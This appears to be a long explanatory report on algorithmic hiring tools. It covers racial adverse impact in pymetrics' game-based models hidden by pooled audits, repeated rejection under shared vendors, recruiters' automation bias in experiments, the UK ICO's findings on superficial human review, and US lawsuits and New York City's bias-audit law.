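Both jobs fail the 80% rule, but the combined figures look perfect. Someone from group A who wants to work in finance gains nothing from the warehouse results. US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and Bommasani and colleagues call a vendor's pooled figure an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete" use of those guidelines.

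### What they found

The table shows the results for the four largest racial groups. A position is "flagged" if it met both conditions after a statistical correction.

| Group | Recommended overall | Ratio to white rate (calculated) | Flagged positions | Share of group's applications that went to them | Share of group's applicants who applied to at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 25.87% | 30.70% |
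| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 14.74% | 18.53% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 1.56% | 2.03% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 0.82% | 1.09% |

The correction was necessary because, among several hundred positions, some will seem to have adverse impact by chance. Without it, 136 positions would be flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants instead of 82. The researchers note that the higher number may still matter legally, because a regulator could investigate a single employer without testing hundreds of others.

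The researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race, and they could calculate a result for Black applicants in only 772 of the 1,746 positions. The 10.62% figure covers only those 772, and the rate of adverse impact in the other 974 is unknown.

Adverse impact against Black applicants varied by occupation. After the correction, the researchers found it in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions (17%), 16 of 115 in business and finance (14%), and 2 of 64 in sales (3%).

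Differences between men and women were much rarer, with 17 flagged positions for women and one for men. The researchers also divided applicants into eight groups by race and gender and compared each group with the most successful one. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 25.87% for all Black applicants, which came from comparing four groups, because the highest success rate tends to be higher when there are more groups.

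### Applications, applicants and lost recommendations

Many accounts of the study confuse applications with applicants. eWeek's *Stanford Study* and Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) both give 26% as the share of Black applicants affected by adverse impact. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), makes the same mistake. The 26% figure is the share of applications from Black candidates. The share of Black applicants is higher, at 30.70%, because a person who applied for three jobs counts if even one of those jobs was flagged.

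Neither percentage shows how many people lost a recommendation because of the disparity, since some Black applicants to flagged positions were recommended and some of the others would have missed out even at the most successful group's rate. The researchers estimate that if the models had recommended every group at that rate in the flagged positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants would have advanced, about 7% of all their applications and 29% of those they sent to flagged positions. The shortfall for Asian applicants was larger, at 29,320 applications, because they applied about five times as often, but it was only about 4% of their total.

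### Why earlier checks missed it

The overall figures agree with the vendor's own. Pymetrics calculated impact ratios for applications it scored in 2022, and BABL AI, an auditing firm, checked them in an audit for New York City's law on hiring software. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) reports ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and a result of "PASS". The audit combined jobs from different employers, so it couldn't detect a problem confined to some of those jobs.

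The warehouse and finance example exaggerates how neatly the differences cancelled out. Co-author Sarah Bana told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that such a reversal is "roughly the pattern we found". But Black applicants had the lowest selection rate overall, and they didn't have the highest average impact ratio in any occupational group the paper lists. Pooling the figures therefore obscured the size of the gap in certain jobs more than its direction.

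The 2021 audit confirmed that pymetrics also tested each model for bias before using it, but on past players rather than the job's actual applicants. The later findings suggest that some models passed this test and still had an adverse impact in use, although the paper doesn't compare the two results for each model.

It's also unclear why the models favored some groups, since they didn't use race as an input. Bana guesses that behavior in the games acted as a proxy for race. In the balloon game, she says, someone living in poverty may have a very different attitude to risk from someone who has never missed a meal. She also suggests that the employers' current staff may not have been very diverse, so the models learned to favor similar candidates. She stresses that the study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

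### The vendor's response

Harver does not seem to have published a reply. It didn't respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and Marketplace couldn't reach pymetrics, according to its report *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*. In an undated public note accompanying BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results*, Harver had said that candidates of different sexes and races have "nearly equal chances of advancing". That fairly describes the pooled figures, but not the flagged positions.

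A newer audit covers a different Harver product, which scores personality, cognitive ability and job skills. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.846 and again reports a pass. Only 271 applicants had a known race, including 104 Black and 12 Asian applicants. All 12 Asian applicants were recommended, so their group had the highest rate. Without them, Hispanic applicants would have had the highest rate, and the ratio for Black applicants would have been 0.93. A sample this small can't show whether the product has an adverse impact in particular jobs.

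### How far the results apply

About 60% of applicants didn't report their race, so Bommasani and colleagues think they undercounted the people affected, which seems right. But the percentages could be too high or too low if people who reported their race did better or worse in the games than those who didn't.

The researchers applied a US standard to a global dataset. Only about a third of the applicants who gave their country were in the United States, and London was the most common city. Some of the flagged positions may therefore fall outside US law, and the paper doesn't report separate results for US jobs. Even in the US, adverse impact doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because an employer may be able to justify a selection method that predicts job performance.

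The researchers had no data on who got hired or how well they did the job, so they couldn't tell whether pymetrics' models predict job performance or whether the models rejected good candidates. The data also end in 2022 and come from one vendor's games. A tool that reads résumés with a language model could have larger or smaller gaps, or gaps in the other direction. The lesson about checking each job separately applies to any tool, because it depends on arithmetic and not on how the software works.

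### Rejection from every job

The researchers also examined what happened to people who applied for several jobs through pymetrics. If the analyst applicant applies to four employers, she might expect four separate judgments. The researchers asked how often people would be rejected everywhere if that were true. For someone who applies for k jobs, with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, the answer is:

chance of rejection everywhere = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

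On average, pymetrics' models didn't recommend 41.8% of applicants. If every job had this rejection rate and the results were independent, someone who applied for four jobs would have about a 3% chance of being recommended for none of them, and someone who applied for ten would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance. These figures only approximate the independence baseline, which the researchers calculated using the actual rate for each job.

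Of the people who applied to four jobs, the models rejected 10% from all four, and of those who applied to ten, they rejected 4% from all ten. For every number of applications the researchers tested, the models rejected more people from every job than the baseline predicted.

The 4% is less certain than the 10% because it represents only about 21 of the 522 people who made exactly ten applications. The 10% represents roughly 3,600 of the 35,712 people who made four. Most applicants (84%) applied for only one job through pymetrics, so they couldn't have been rejected repeatedly in this dataset.

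One cause is that when two employers use the same model, an applicant gets the same score from both. Lichtenberg writes that this happens whenever two companies use pymetrics, but the researchers found that companies shared only 42 models, and very few people applied to two employers using the same one. Usually, employers used different models that scored the same stored game results. If two banks' models both give higher scores for quick reactions, a slow player will probably do badly with both.

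### Would more applications help?

The researchers asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants with models for jobs they hadn't applied for. They got results for 939 people and 495 models. Every person was recommended by at least 52 models, or about 11%, so no one in the sample was rejected by all of them.

Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers ran a second simulation with a narrower choice of jobs. If one person applied for job X and another applied for both X and Y, the researchers treated Y as a job the first person might also consider. They then picked jobs at random from each person's list. A person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

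Hardly anyone in the real data came close to 25 applications, and only 19 people made 20 or more. A recommendation also doesn't guarantee an interview, so an applicant who wanted to be nearly certain of getting one would need to apply for even more jobs.

### Does this happen without a shared vendor?

Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with the fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters sent to 108 large US companies. In that study, rejection everywhere was about as common as the independence baseline predicted. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

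The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, so there was little reason for the same ones to fail repeatedly. Real applicants differ in ability and experience. Twenty recruiters working separately would often reject the same people if they were all good at spotting weak candidates, and their results would also exceed the baseline. To separate the effect of a shared vendor from differences between applicants, researchers would need to follow the same real people as they apply for jobs that use different screening methods.

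The fictitious applicants were also more likely to be rejected everywhere in absolute terms. Of those with four applications, 29% heard from no employer, while pymetrics' models rejected 10% of people with four applications every time. The gap doesn't show that pymetrics was more generous, because a recommendation is easier to get than a call from an employer. Comparing the rate of rejection with the baseline measures how closely decisions agree, not how many people get through.

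### Is a shared algorithm worse than many separate ones?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the worry about repeated rejection is mostly mistaken. Their paper is partly a response to earlier work by Kathleen Creel, who helped analyze the pymetrics data. Raghavan helped develop one of the best-known models of how shared algorithms can make hiring worse.

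They argue mainly that a shared algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. Suppose two employers each have one job, and there are three candidates. If both employers rank Ana first, Ben second and Cara third, the first hires Ana, the second hires Ben, and Cara is left without a job. If the employers use different rankings, someone else may miss out, but one person still does. When all rankings are equally likely, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out under either system.

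This example also shows why rejection by one employer doesn't have to mean rejection by the next. Ben loses the first job to Ana, but Ana is no longer available when the second employer chooses. With Pymetrics, however, a candidate who scored below 0.5 didn't move up when stronger candidates found jobs elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms with fixed cut-offs would let more people through, but point out that this wouldn't create more jobs.

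Creel argues that applicants lose something important if no person ever considers them. Hedden and Raghavan agree that reaching an interview can provide practice or encouragement, but think it usually matters little to someone who doesn't get the job. The pymetrics data record who passed the first stage but not who ended up employed, which is the outcome that concerns Hedden and Raghavan.

A shared algorithm could still exclude an entire racial group if it were biased enough. Separate algorithms are unlikely to all share such an extreme bias, but Hedden and Raghavan show that a person can miss out on every job even if no employer ranks her badly. If 90 employers all rank her second and each ranks a different person first, she gets no job. Which system is more likely to exclude a group therefore depends on how biased the algorithms are. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier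 to detect when one algorithm makes all the decisions. The pymetrics study partly supports this, because outsiders could find patterns across 156 employers in one vendor's records, but only after they got access to them.

Another objection is that someone who fails an interview can usually prepare better for the next one, but preparing doesn't help if the second employer reuses the first one's result. Hedden and Raghavan call this a caricature of a shared system, since a good algorithm would respond when people gain skills or qualifications. Their reply fits pymetrics less well, because pymetrics came fairly close to the caricature by reusing the same game results for 330 days. Applicants could improve their résumés during that time, but the models didn't read them.

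The objection they take most seriously is that a shared algorithm wastes information. In Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg's model, two employers choose between their own imperfect algorithms and a more accurate shared one. Each does better by choosing the shared one, whatever the other does. When both do, however, their hires can be worse on average than if both had used their own, because separate algorithms make different mistakes. A shared algorithm may also keep choosing familiar kinds of candidates, so employers never learn how other kinds would have performed.

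Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores. This could preserve the variety of judgments and might produce better decisions than separate algorithms would. They leave open whether it is practical, since competing vendors would have to share their scores with one another or with someone who could combine them.

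## Do recruiters catch the software's mistakes?

Recruiters catch some of the software's mistakes, but they also overrule it when it is right. In one experiment, professional recruiters' changes made an accurate tool's decisions worse overall. In another, members of the public mostly copied a biased tool's preferences. At real employers, reviewers often barely look at applicants with low scores, so they are unlikely to find good candidates whom the software has underrated.

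In a survey mentioned in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organizations with AI hiring tools said that a person reviews every rejection. How much this protects applicants depends on what the reviewer does.

### What a reviewer needs

A recruiter would have to open the analyst applicant's résumé to find the parsing error that cut her score from 80 to 50. The recruiter would also need a reason to doubt the score, and a 50 looks the same whether the applicant is weak or the software misread her résumé.

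The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example in its *Key findings* of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. At two minutes each, one person would need 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to read them all.

The recruiter also needs the power to advance an applicant despite a low score. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says a reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". Helping to set up the tool isn't enough, because that happens long before anyone decides on a particular applicant.

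### Why people follow a score

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when one's own judgment would have been better. A recruiter with this bias might think the analyst applicant's résumé looks strong but still reject her, assuming the software detected something the recruiter missed. Anchoring is a related effect in which the first number a person sees pulls later estimates toward it. A recruiter who would have given her 80 from the résumé alone might settle on 65 after seeing the software's score of 50.

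Recruiters may also follow a tool because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a mathematical model to show how this can make a better tool lead to worse decisions. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and checking an application subtracts 0.2 for time and effort. In the model, she always decides correctly if she checks, so checking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

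If the tool is right 75% of the time, the recruiter does better by checking every application, and she makes no mistakes. If it is right 85% of the time, she does better by following it without checking, but her employer doesn't benefit, because she now gets 15% of decisions wrong.

In the full model, the tool is surer about some candidates than others. The recruiter checks an application only when

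C ≤ probability that the candidate is good ≤ 1 − C

where C is the cost of checking. With a cost of 0.2, she would check a candidate whom the tool gives a 60% chance of being good, but not one at 90% or 5%. A more accurate tool gives more probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so she checks fewer applications.

### An experiment with professional recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters from an online freelance platform. All had at least a year's experience, and 89% were based in the US. They reviewed applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data on people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could compare each decision with the person's math score.

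Recruiters were randomly assigned either no tool or one of three tools, which were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. Those with a tool could read in the instructions how accurate it was. Each recruiter reviewed four applications alone, then eight with their assigned tool, if any, and feedback on their answers, and finally the 32 that counted. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

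The table covers the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The accuracy and time figures for the three tools are the averages for recruiters without a tool plus the paper's estimated differences.

| Tool's accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
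| More than 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters gained little from the tool that was right 85% of the time. They were right 74% of the time when using it, and would have done better by always following it. Judging by how often they followed the tool, in every 100 decisions they overruled about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations and 8 of its 15 wrong ones.

This breakdown is less certain than the overall loss, because the same calculation for the 75% tool implies that recruiters caught almost all of its mistakes. That is hard to believe, since they were right only 72% of the time without help.

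The clearest evidence that recruiters overrule good recommendations comes from those who used the most accurate tool. They knew it was almost always right but still went against it about 15% of the time. The tool improved accuracy by 17 percentage points among recruiters with less HR experience and by 11 points among those with more. That difference could be due to chance, but Dell'Acqua reports that experienced recruiters were generally more likely to go against the tool's advice.

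### Does a better tool make recruiters careless?

Dell'Acqua concludes that more accurate software can make recruiters less attentive. The evidence on time is fairly strong. Recruiters with the 75% accurate tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate tool. They didn't open significantly more sections of the applications, so they seem to have spent the extra time on information they had already found.

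The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters with the 75% tool made slightly more correct decisions, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference was clearer on a 10-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but the p-value was still 0.05 to 0.06.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear if the experiment were repeated. He also points out that, besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions said the 85% tool had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% tool had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The wording may have affected how carefully recruiters worked.

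Recruiters with the high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI (74.4% versus 72.3%), although the difference could be due to chance. Collins quotes a passage from the book *Co-Intelligence* in which Ethan Mollick incorrectly says that they made worse decisions.

Collins argues that employers should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one, since the 85% tool would have done better alone. This makes sense for a task with one clear criterion and a tool of known accuracy, but an employer buying a screening tool usually has neither. Recruiters may also know things about the job that the tool doesn't.

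Other research suggests that personality traits such as extraversion and self-confidence affect how likely recruiters are to trust AI recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) summarizes these findings, which come from studies by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux and by Gonzalez and others.

### An experiment with a biased tool

Wilson, Sim and colleagues studied whether people would correct a tool that favored one race. (Kyra Wilson also wrote the earlier résumé-ranking study with Caliskan; a different Wilson audited pymetrics.) Their 528 participants were members of the US public recruited online, not HR professionals.

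In each round, participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose both men from one group and one from the other.

Participants did one round without AI and then three with simulated recommendations, which were balanced, moderately biased or completely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real embedding models had ranked similar résumés. The table shows the results for high-paid jobs.

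| Simulated recommendations | How often they favored white candidates | How often participants favored white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favored white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favored non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Recommended only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Recommended only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the moderate bias almost exactly. When the AI recommended candidates from only one group, they resisted slightly but still chose both of its preferred candidates about 90% of the time. For low-paid jobs, the figure was about 85%.

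The simulated AI never recommended an obviously unqualified candidate, so these results don't show whether people would follow a tool that did. Because the other four candidates were about equally good, following the AI in any one round was a reasonable choice. The bias would be easier to see over many rounds, but each participant completed only three with recommendations.

The experiment shows that a human reviewer who isn't biased when working alone can still pass on a tool's bias. Participants who called the recommendations poor weren't fully protected from this. They still chose white candidates for high-paid jobs much less often when the AI recommended only non-white ones.

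The researchers excluded 345 of the 2,300 rounds because participants had chosen the unqualified candidate, which the researchers treated as a sign of inattention. They also dropped 429 rounds because of an error in how often the AI had recommended candidates.

Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, wrongly describes the participants as recruiters. Many had a little experience hiring or managing people, and an exploratory analysis found no sign that hiring experience changed the results. Professional recruiters might therefore behave similarly, but the experiment didn't test them.

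Studies of real hiring have reached different conclusions. Bommasani and colleagues cite research at a large company in which people who used algorithmic recommendations made more discriminatory judgments than people working without them. But NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a study of a recruitment platform in which lists of candidates were fairest by gender when recruiters and AI worked together, less fair when recruiters worked alone, and least fair when the AI worked alone. Recruiters produced fairer lists when they put more effort into them.

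### How far down the list do people look?

Recruiters can't correct the software's mistake about an applicant they never consider. Bommasani and colleagues say in a footnote that when an employer has fewer applications, people in the lower half of a ranking can still make the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. Those figures overstate the chances these applicants had.

The 18% and 31% figures come from *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment with 142 online workers in Europe. Participants saw lists of 10 or 20 fictitious candidates and chose one or three. The figures are the shares of chosen candidates who came from the bottom half of the list. If position made no difference, the share would be 50%.

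Suppose people choose one candidate from a list of ten, and 18% of their choices come from the bottom half. Each of the five lower candidates then has about a 4% chance of being chosen, compared with 16% for each of the upper five.

The 18% figure is for jobs where candidates' qualifications varied widely, such as front-end developer and pediatric nurse, and the 31% figure is for jobs where candidates were more alike, such as driver and warehouse specialist. Choosing few people from the bottom half isn't necessarily a mistake, because the best candidates were often at the top. A careful reviewer should choose fewer from the bottom half when candidates differ a lot.

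Showing participants the same candidates in different orders gives better evidence that order matters. When the list favored European candidates, non-European candidates were 22% less likely to be chosen than European ones. When the list ranked everyone by qualifications, the gap was 12%. When it favored non-European candidates, the gap almost disappeared but didn't reverse. Participants' choices therefore depended on both the order and the candidates' backgrounds.

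Fabris and colleagues cite earlier research in which professional recruiters looked further down ranked lists than ordinary search users did. But even a 20-person list is much shorter than the lists many employers have to review.

### What the UK regulator found

The ICO talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about their use of automated recruitment tools. Most said the tools only supported human decisions. These employers typically required hiring managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and choose who went to the next stage.

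The ICO concluded that in practice many recruiters were probably letting the software decide. It often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. The managers either approved the low scores without real consideration or didn't get involved at all.

In one of the ICO's case studies, a manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those red rejections as fully automated decisions, even though she clicked the button, so UK law requires extra safeguards.

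Applicants for the same job can therefore get very different treatment, and those with wrongly low scores may get the least human review even though they need it most. A manager will probably read the analyst applicant's answers and compare them with her résumé if she scores green. But if a parsing error turns her score red, the same manager may reject her without finding the error.

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* says these findings come from voluntary discussions, "not an audit or investigation". The report doesn't name the employers or say how many had inadequate reviews, and the ICO didn't examine what happened to applicants. Employers worried about their practices may have been less willing to take part, so practices across all employers could be worse than these findings suggest.

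In its 2024 audit of recruitment tool developers, the ICO warned that employers could use suitability scores to make decisions, even though many developers hadn't designed or marketed them for that purpose. Its 2026 findings suggest that some employers now do so. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

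The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (March 2026) called on businesses to review how they use automated decisions in recruitment. The regulator accepts that employers buy these tools to reduce human work. But if employers want to rely on human review, they have to apply it to every candidate, not just those with high scores.

### Hiding the score or judging first

The simplest way to prevent a score from influencing a recruiter is not to show it. In the experiment with a biased tool, people who saw no recommendations chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. But Dell'Acqua's recruiters were less accurate with no tool than with the 75%-accurate tool, so hiding a useful score can lead to worse decisions.

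An employer could instead hide the score only from final interviewers, as in the field experiments by Aka and colleagues. This keeps the score from influencing the interview but doesn't help applicants the software has already screened out.

Alternatively, a recruiter could record her own judgment before seeing the score and investigate any large difference. One manager in the study by Li and colleagues did something similar, marking answers by hand. Neither experiment tested this method. Participants in both first judged some applicants without AI, but they didn't then see the AI's recommendations for those applicants.

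### Training, reasons and a better display

Wilson and colleagues tested an exercise similar to the bias training that some employers use. Before choosing candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. The others took it afterward.

The researchers report that taking the test first could increase the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by 13%. The evidence for this is weak, because the order of the tasks had a significant effect overall but none of the direct comparisons between groups was significant. In the comparison of white and Asian candidates, the change came mainly because participants chose fewer Asian candidates for low-paid jobs, which wouldn't help Asian applicants.

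Training can also fail because people don't have time to follow it. The manager in the ICO's case study, for example, knew she should review all the scores. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment practiced on eight applications with feedback and still overruled many correct recommendations. All of them got this practice, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

Written reasons could come from either the software or the reviewer. Research that Wilson and colleagues summarize suggests that an AI's explanations sometimes make people less likely to follow its mistakes, depending on the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task. None of the experiments described here tested requiring reviewers to explain each rejection. This might make them open more applications, but a busy reviewer could just write "low score".

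Showing reviewers full candidate profiles had a small but measurable benefit in an experiment by Fabris and colleagues. Participants who saw full profiles made 27% of their choices from the bottom half of the list, compared with 22% for those who had to click to see earlier jobs and education. The researchers had expected the opposite, because longer profiles require more scrolling. Telling participants that an AI had selected the candidates made no significant difference, so a warning label alone may not make reviewers more careful.

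## What does the law require employers to know and disclose?

No general US federal law requires an employer to explain a screening score. New York City and several states require audits, notices or records, and European law gives applicants rights to information and human review. US discrimination law still applies to screening tools, and an employer that doesn't know what a score measures will struggle to defend it in court.

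### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's recruiting software, and that all of them rejected him. According to HR Dive, some rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that software had made the decisions.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* describes the case's early history. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley revise it. That July she let him proceed with his claims of disparate impact (another name for adverse impact), which doesn't have to be intentional. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency.

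Workday could still be liable as the employers' agent. Federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, and the judge found it plausible that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that the judge relied heavily on how much of the decision Workday's AI allegedly made. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose software only applied an employer's own knockout rule would have a stronger defense. The employer doesn't escape liability by using an agent, so an applicant may have a claim against both companies.

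In May 2025 the judge let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains that at this stage the plaintiffs only had to plausibly allege that they had all faced the same policy. The order didn't find that Workday's tools discriminate.

Workday argued that nobody could belong to the group because its software doesn't recommend applicants or screen them out. The judge disagreed, pointing out that Workday's skills-matching feature labels applicants from "strong" to "low". The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools incorporate assessments from pymetrics. At the hearing, Workday said this feature only connects employers to other companies' AI, but gave no evidence.

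The case grew in July 2025, when the court ruled that the group included applicants scored by HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024. HR Dive reported that in March 2026 the judge rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July she refused to let the company appeal immediately on the age claims.

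The ruling of June 22, 2026 allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law a vendor can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. The plaintiffs therefore don't first have to prove that the employer is liable.

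The judge also let one plaintiff argue that the software treated signs such as medical leave as proxies for illness. If the analyst applicant had taken her year out for cancer treatment, a model that lowered her score because of the gap could raise the same issue. The judge dismissed another plaintiff's new race claim and the argument that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same tools to hire its own staff. She did so because the plaintiffs hadn't had permission to add either one.

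Workday calls the claims false. It told HR Dive that customers control their hiring and that its technology looks only at job qualifications. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on November 10 Workday asked the judge to make them sue individually. It also opposed letting the plaintiffs represent much larger groups in claims about race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age because the data didn't include it, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of those who joined.

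Workday also says the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison is a reasonable argument against inferring discrimination from rejections alone, but it can't show whether the features lowered older applicants' chances, because rejection and silence are common outcomes of any job application. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

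### Who gets to see the evidence

An employer may learn little from a vendor's claim that it tests for bias, as a ruling on May 29, 2026 shows. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that the court denied the plaintiffs' request for data from Workday's bias tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. A public "AI Fact Sheet" saying that Workday tests for bias didn't change the outcome. According to the law firm Houston Harbaugh, Workday limited access to the test data, code and results to people who needed them for that advice.

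A vendor can therefore advertise its testing without giving the results to people who sue it. An employer that wants to see the results should negotiate for access before signing a contract, but the vendor may refuse because sharing them could weaken its claim to confidentiality.

The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Under Workday's contract, the employer owns this data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs had already subpoenaed some third parties, who told them to ask Workday instead. An employer can therefore become involved in a lawsuit against its vendor without being sued itself, and it may have to find out which features it turned on several years ago.

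### Kistler v. Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in California in January 2026, arguing that its scores are consumer reports, like those that background-check companies sell. If a court agrees, applicants would have a right to see their reports and dispute mistakes in them. The plaintiffs don't accuse Eightfold of discrimination.

The argument depends on two definitions in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. A consumer report can include information about someone's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" that an employer uses to decide whether to hire them. The information must come from a consumer reporting agency, a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others.

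Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* says Eightfold meets both definitions. It alleges that the company combines applications with outside data, such as social media profiles and online activity, and scores people from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". It also says employers often discard low-scoring candidates before anyone reads their applications.

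Eightfold denies this, saying it doesn't "scrape social media and the like", according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. Its legal defense is that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). This defense would be strongest if Eightfold scored applicants using only information that they and the employer supplied.

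The source of the data therefore matters a lot. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which helps enforce the law, said that a company could count as a reporting agency if it used data from other employers or public sources to produce scores. The bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025, Built In reports, but that didn't change the law. Eightfold says its platform uses data that candidates chose to share or that customers provided. Even if that is true, the legal question would remain if one customer's data helped score another customer's applicants.

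If the plaintiffs win, employers will also have new duties. Before getting a consumer report, an employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must send them a copy and a summary of their rights. The analyst applicant could then see that the software had missed her job dates and correct the mistake before the employer rejected her.

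The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation, according to the National Law Review, and the plaintiffs in the class action against Eightfold don't need to prove that the scores were biased. A willful violation affecting 10,000 applicants could cost $1 million to $10 million. The case moved to federal court, and Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it in April. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) described the case as still at an early stage late that month.

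### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses a covered tool. The employer must publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

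If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for everyone in the sample:

impact ratio = (share of group above the median) / (highest share for any group)

The median may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 45 from group A and 55 from group B score above the median. The impact ratio is 45/55, or 0.82. If the employer interviews only people who score far above the median, it might choose 10 from group A and 20 from group B. That ratio would be 0.50, but the published audit would still show 0.82.

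The audit covers sex, race and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. It also doesn't test whether the scores predict job performance. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, although the published figures may help someone sue under other discrimination laws. Employers can sometimes rely on an audit that pools data from several employers. Pooling can hide adverse impact in particular jobs, as the pymetrics records showed.

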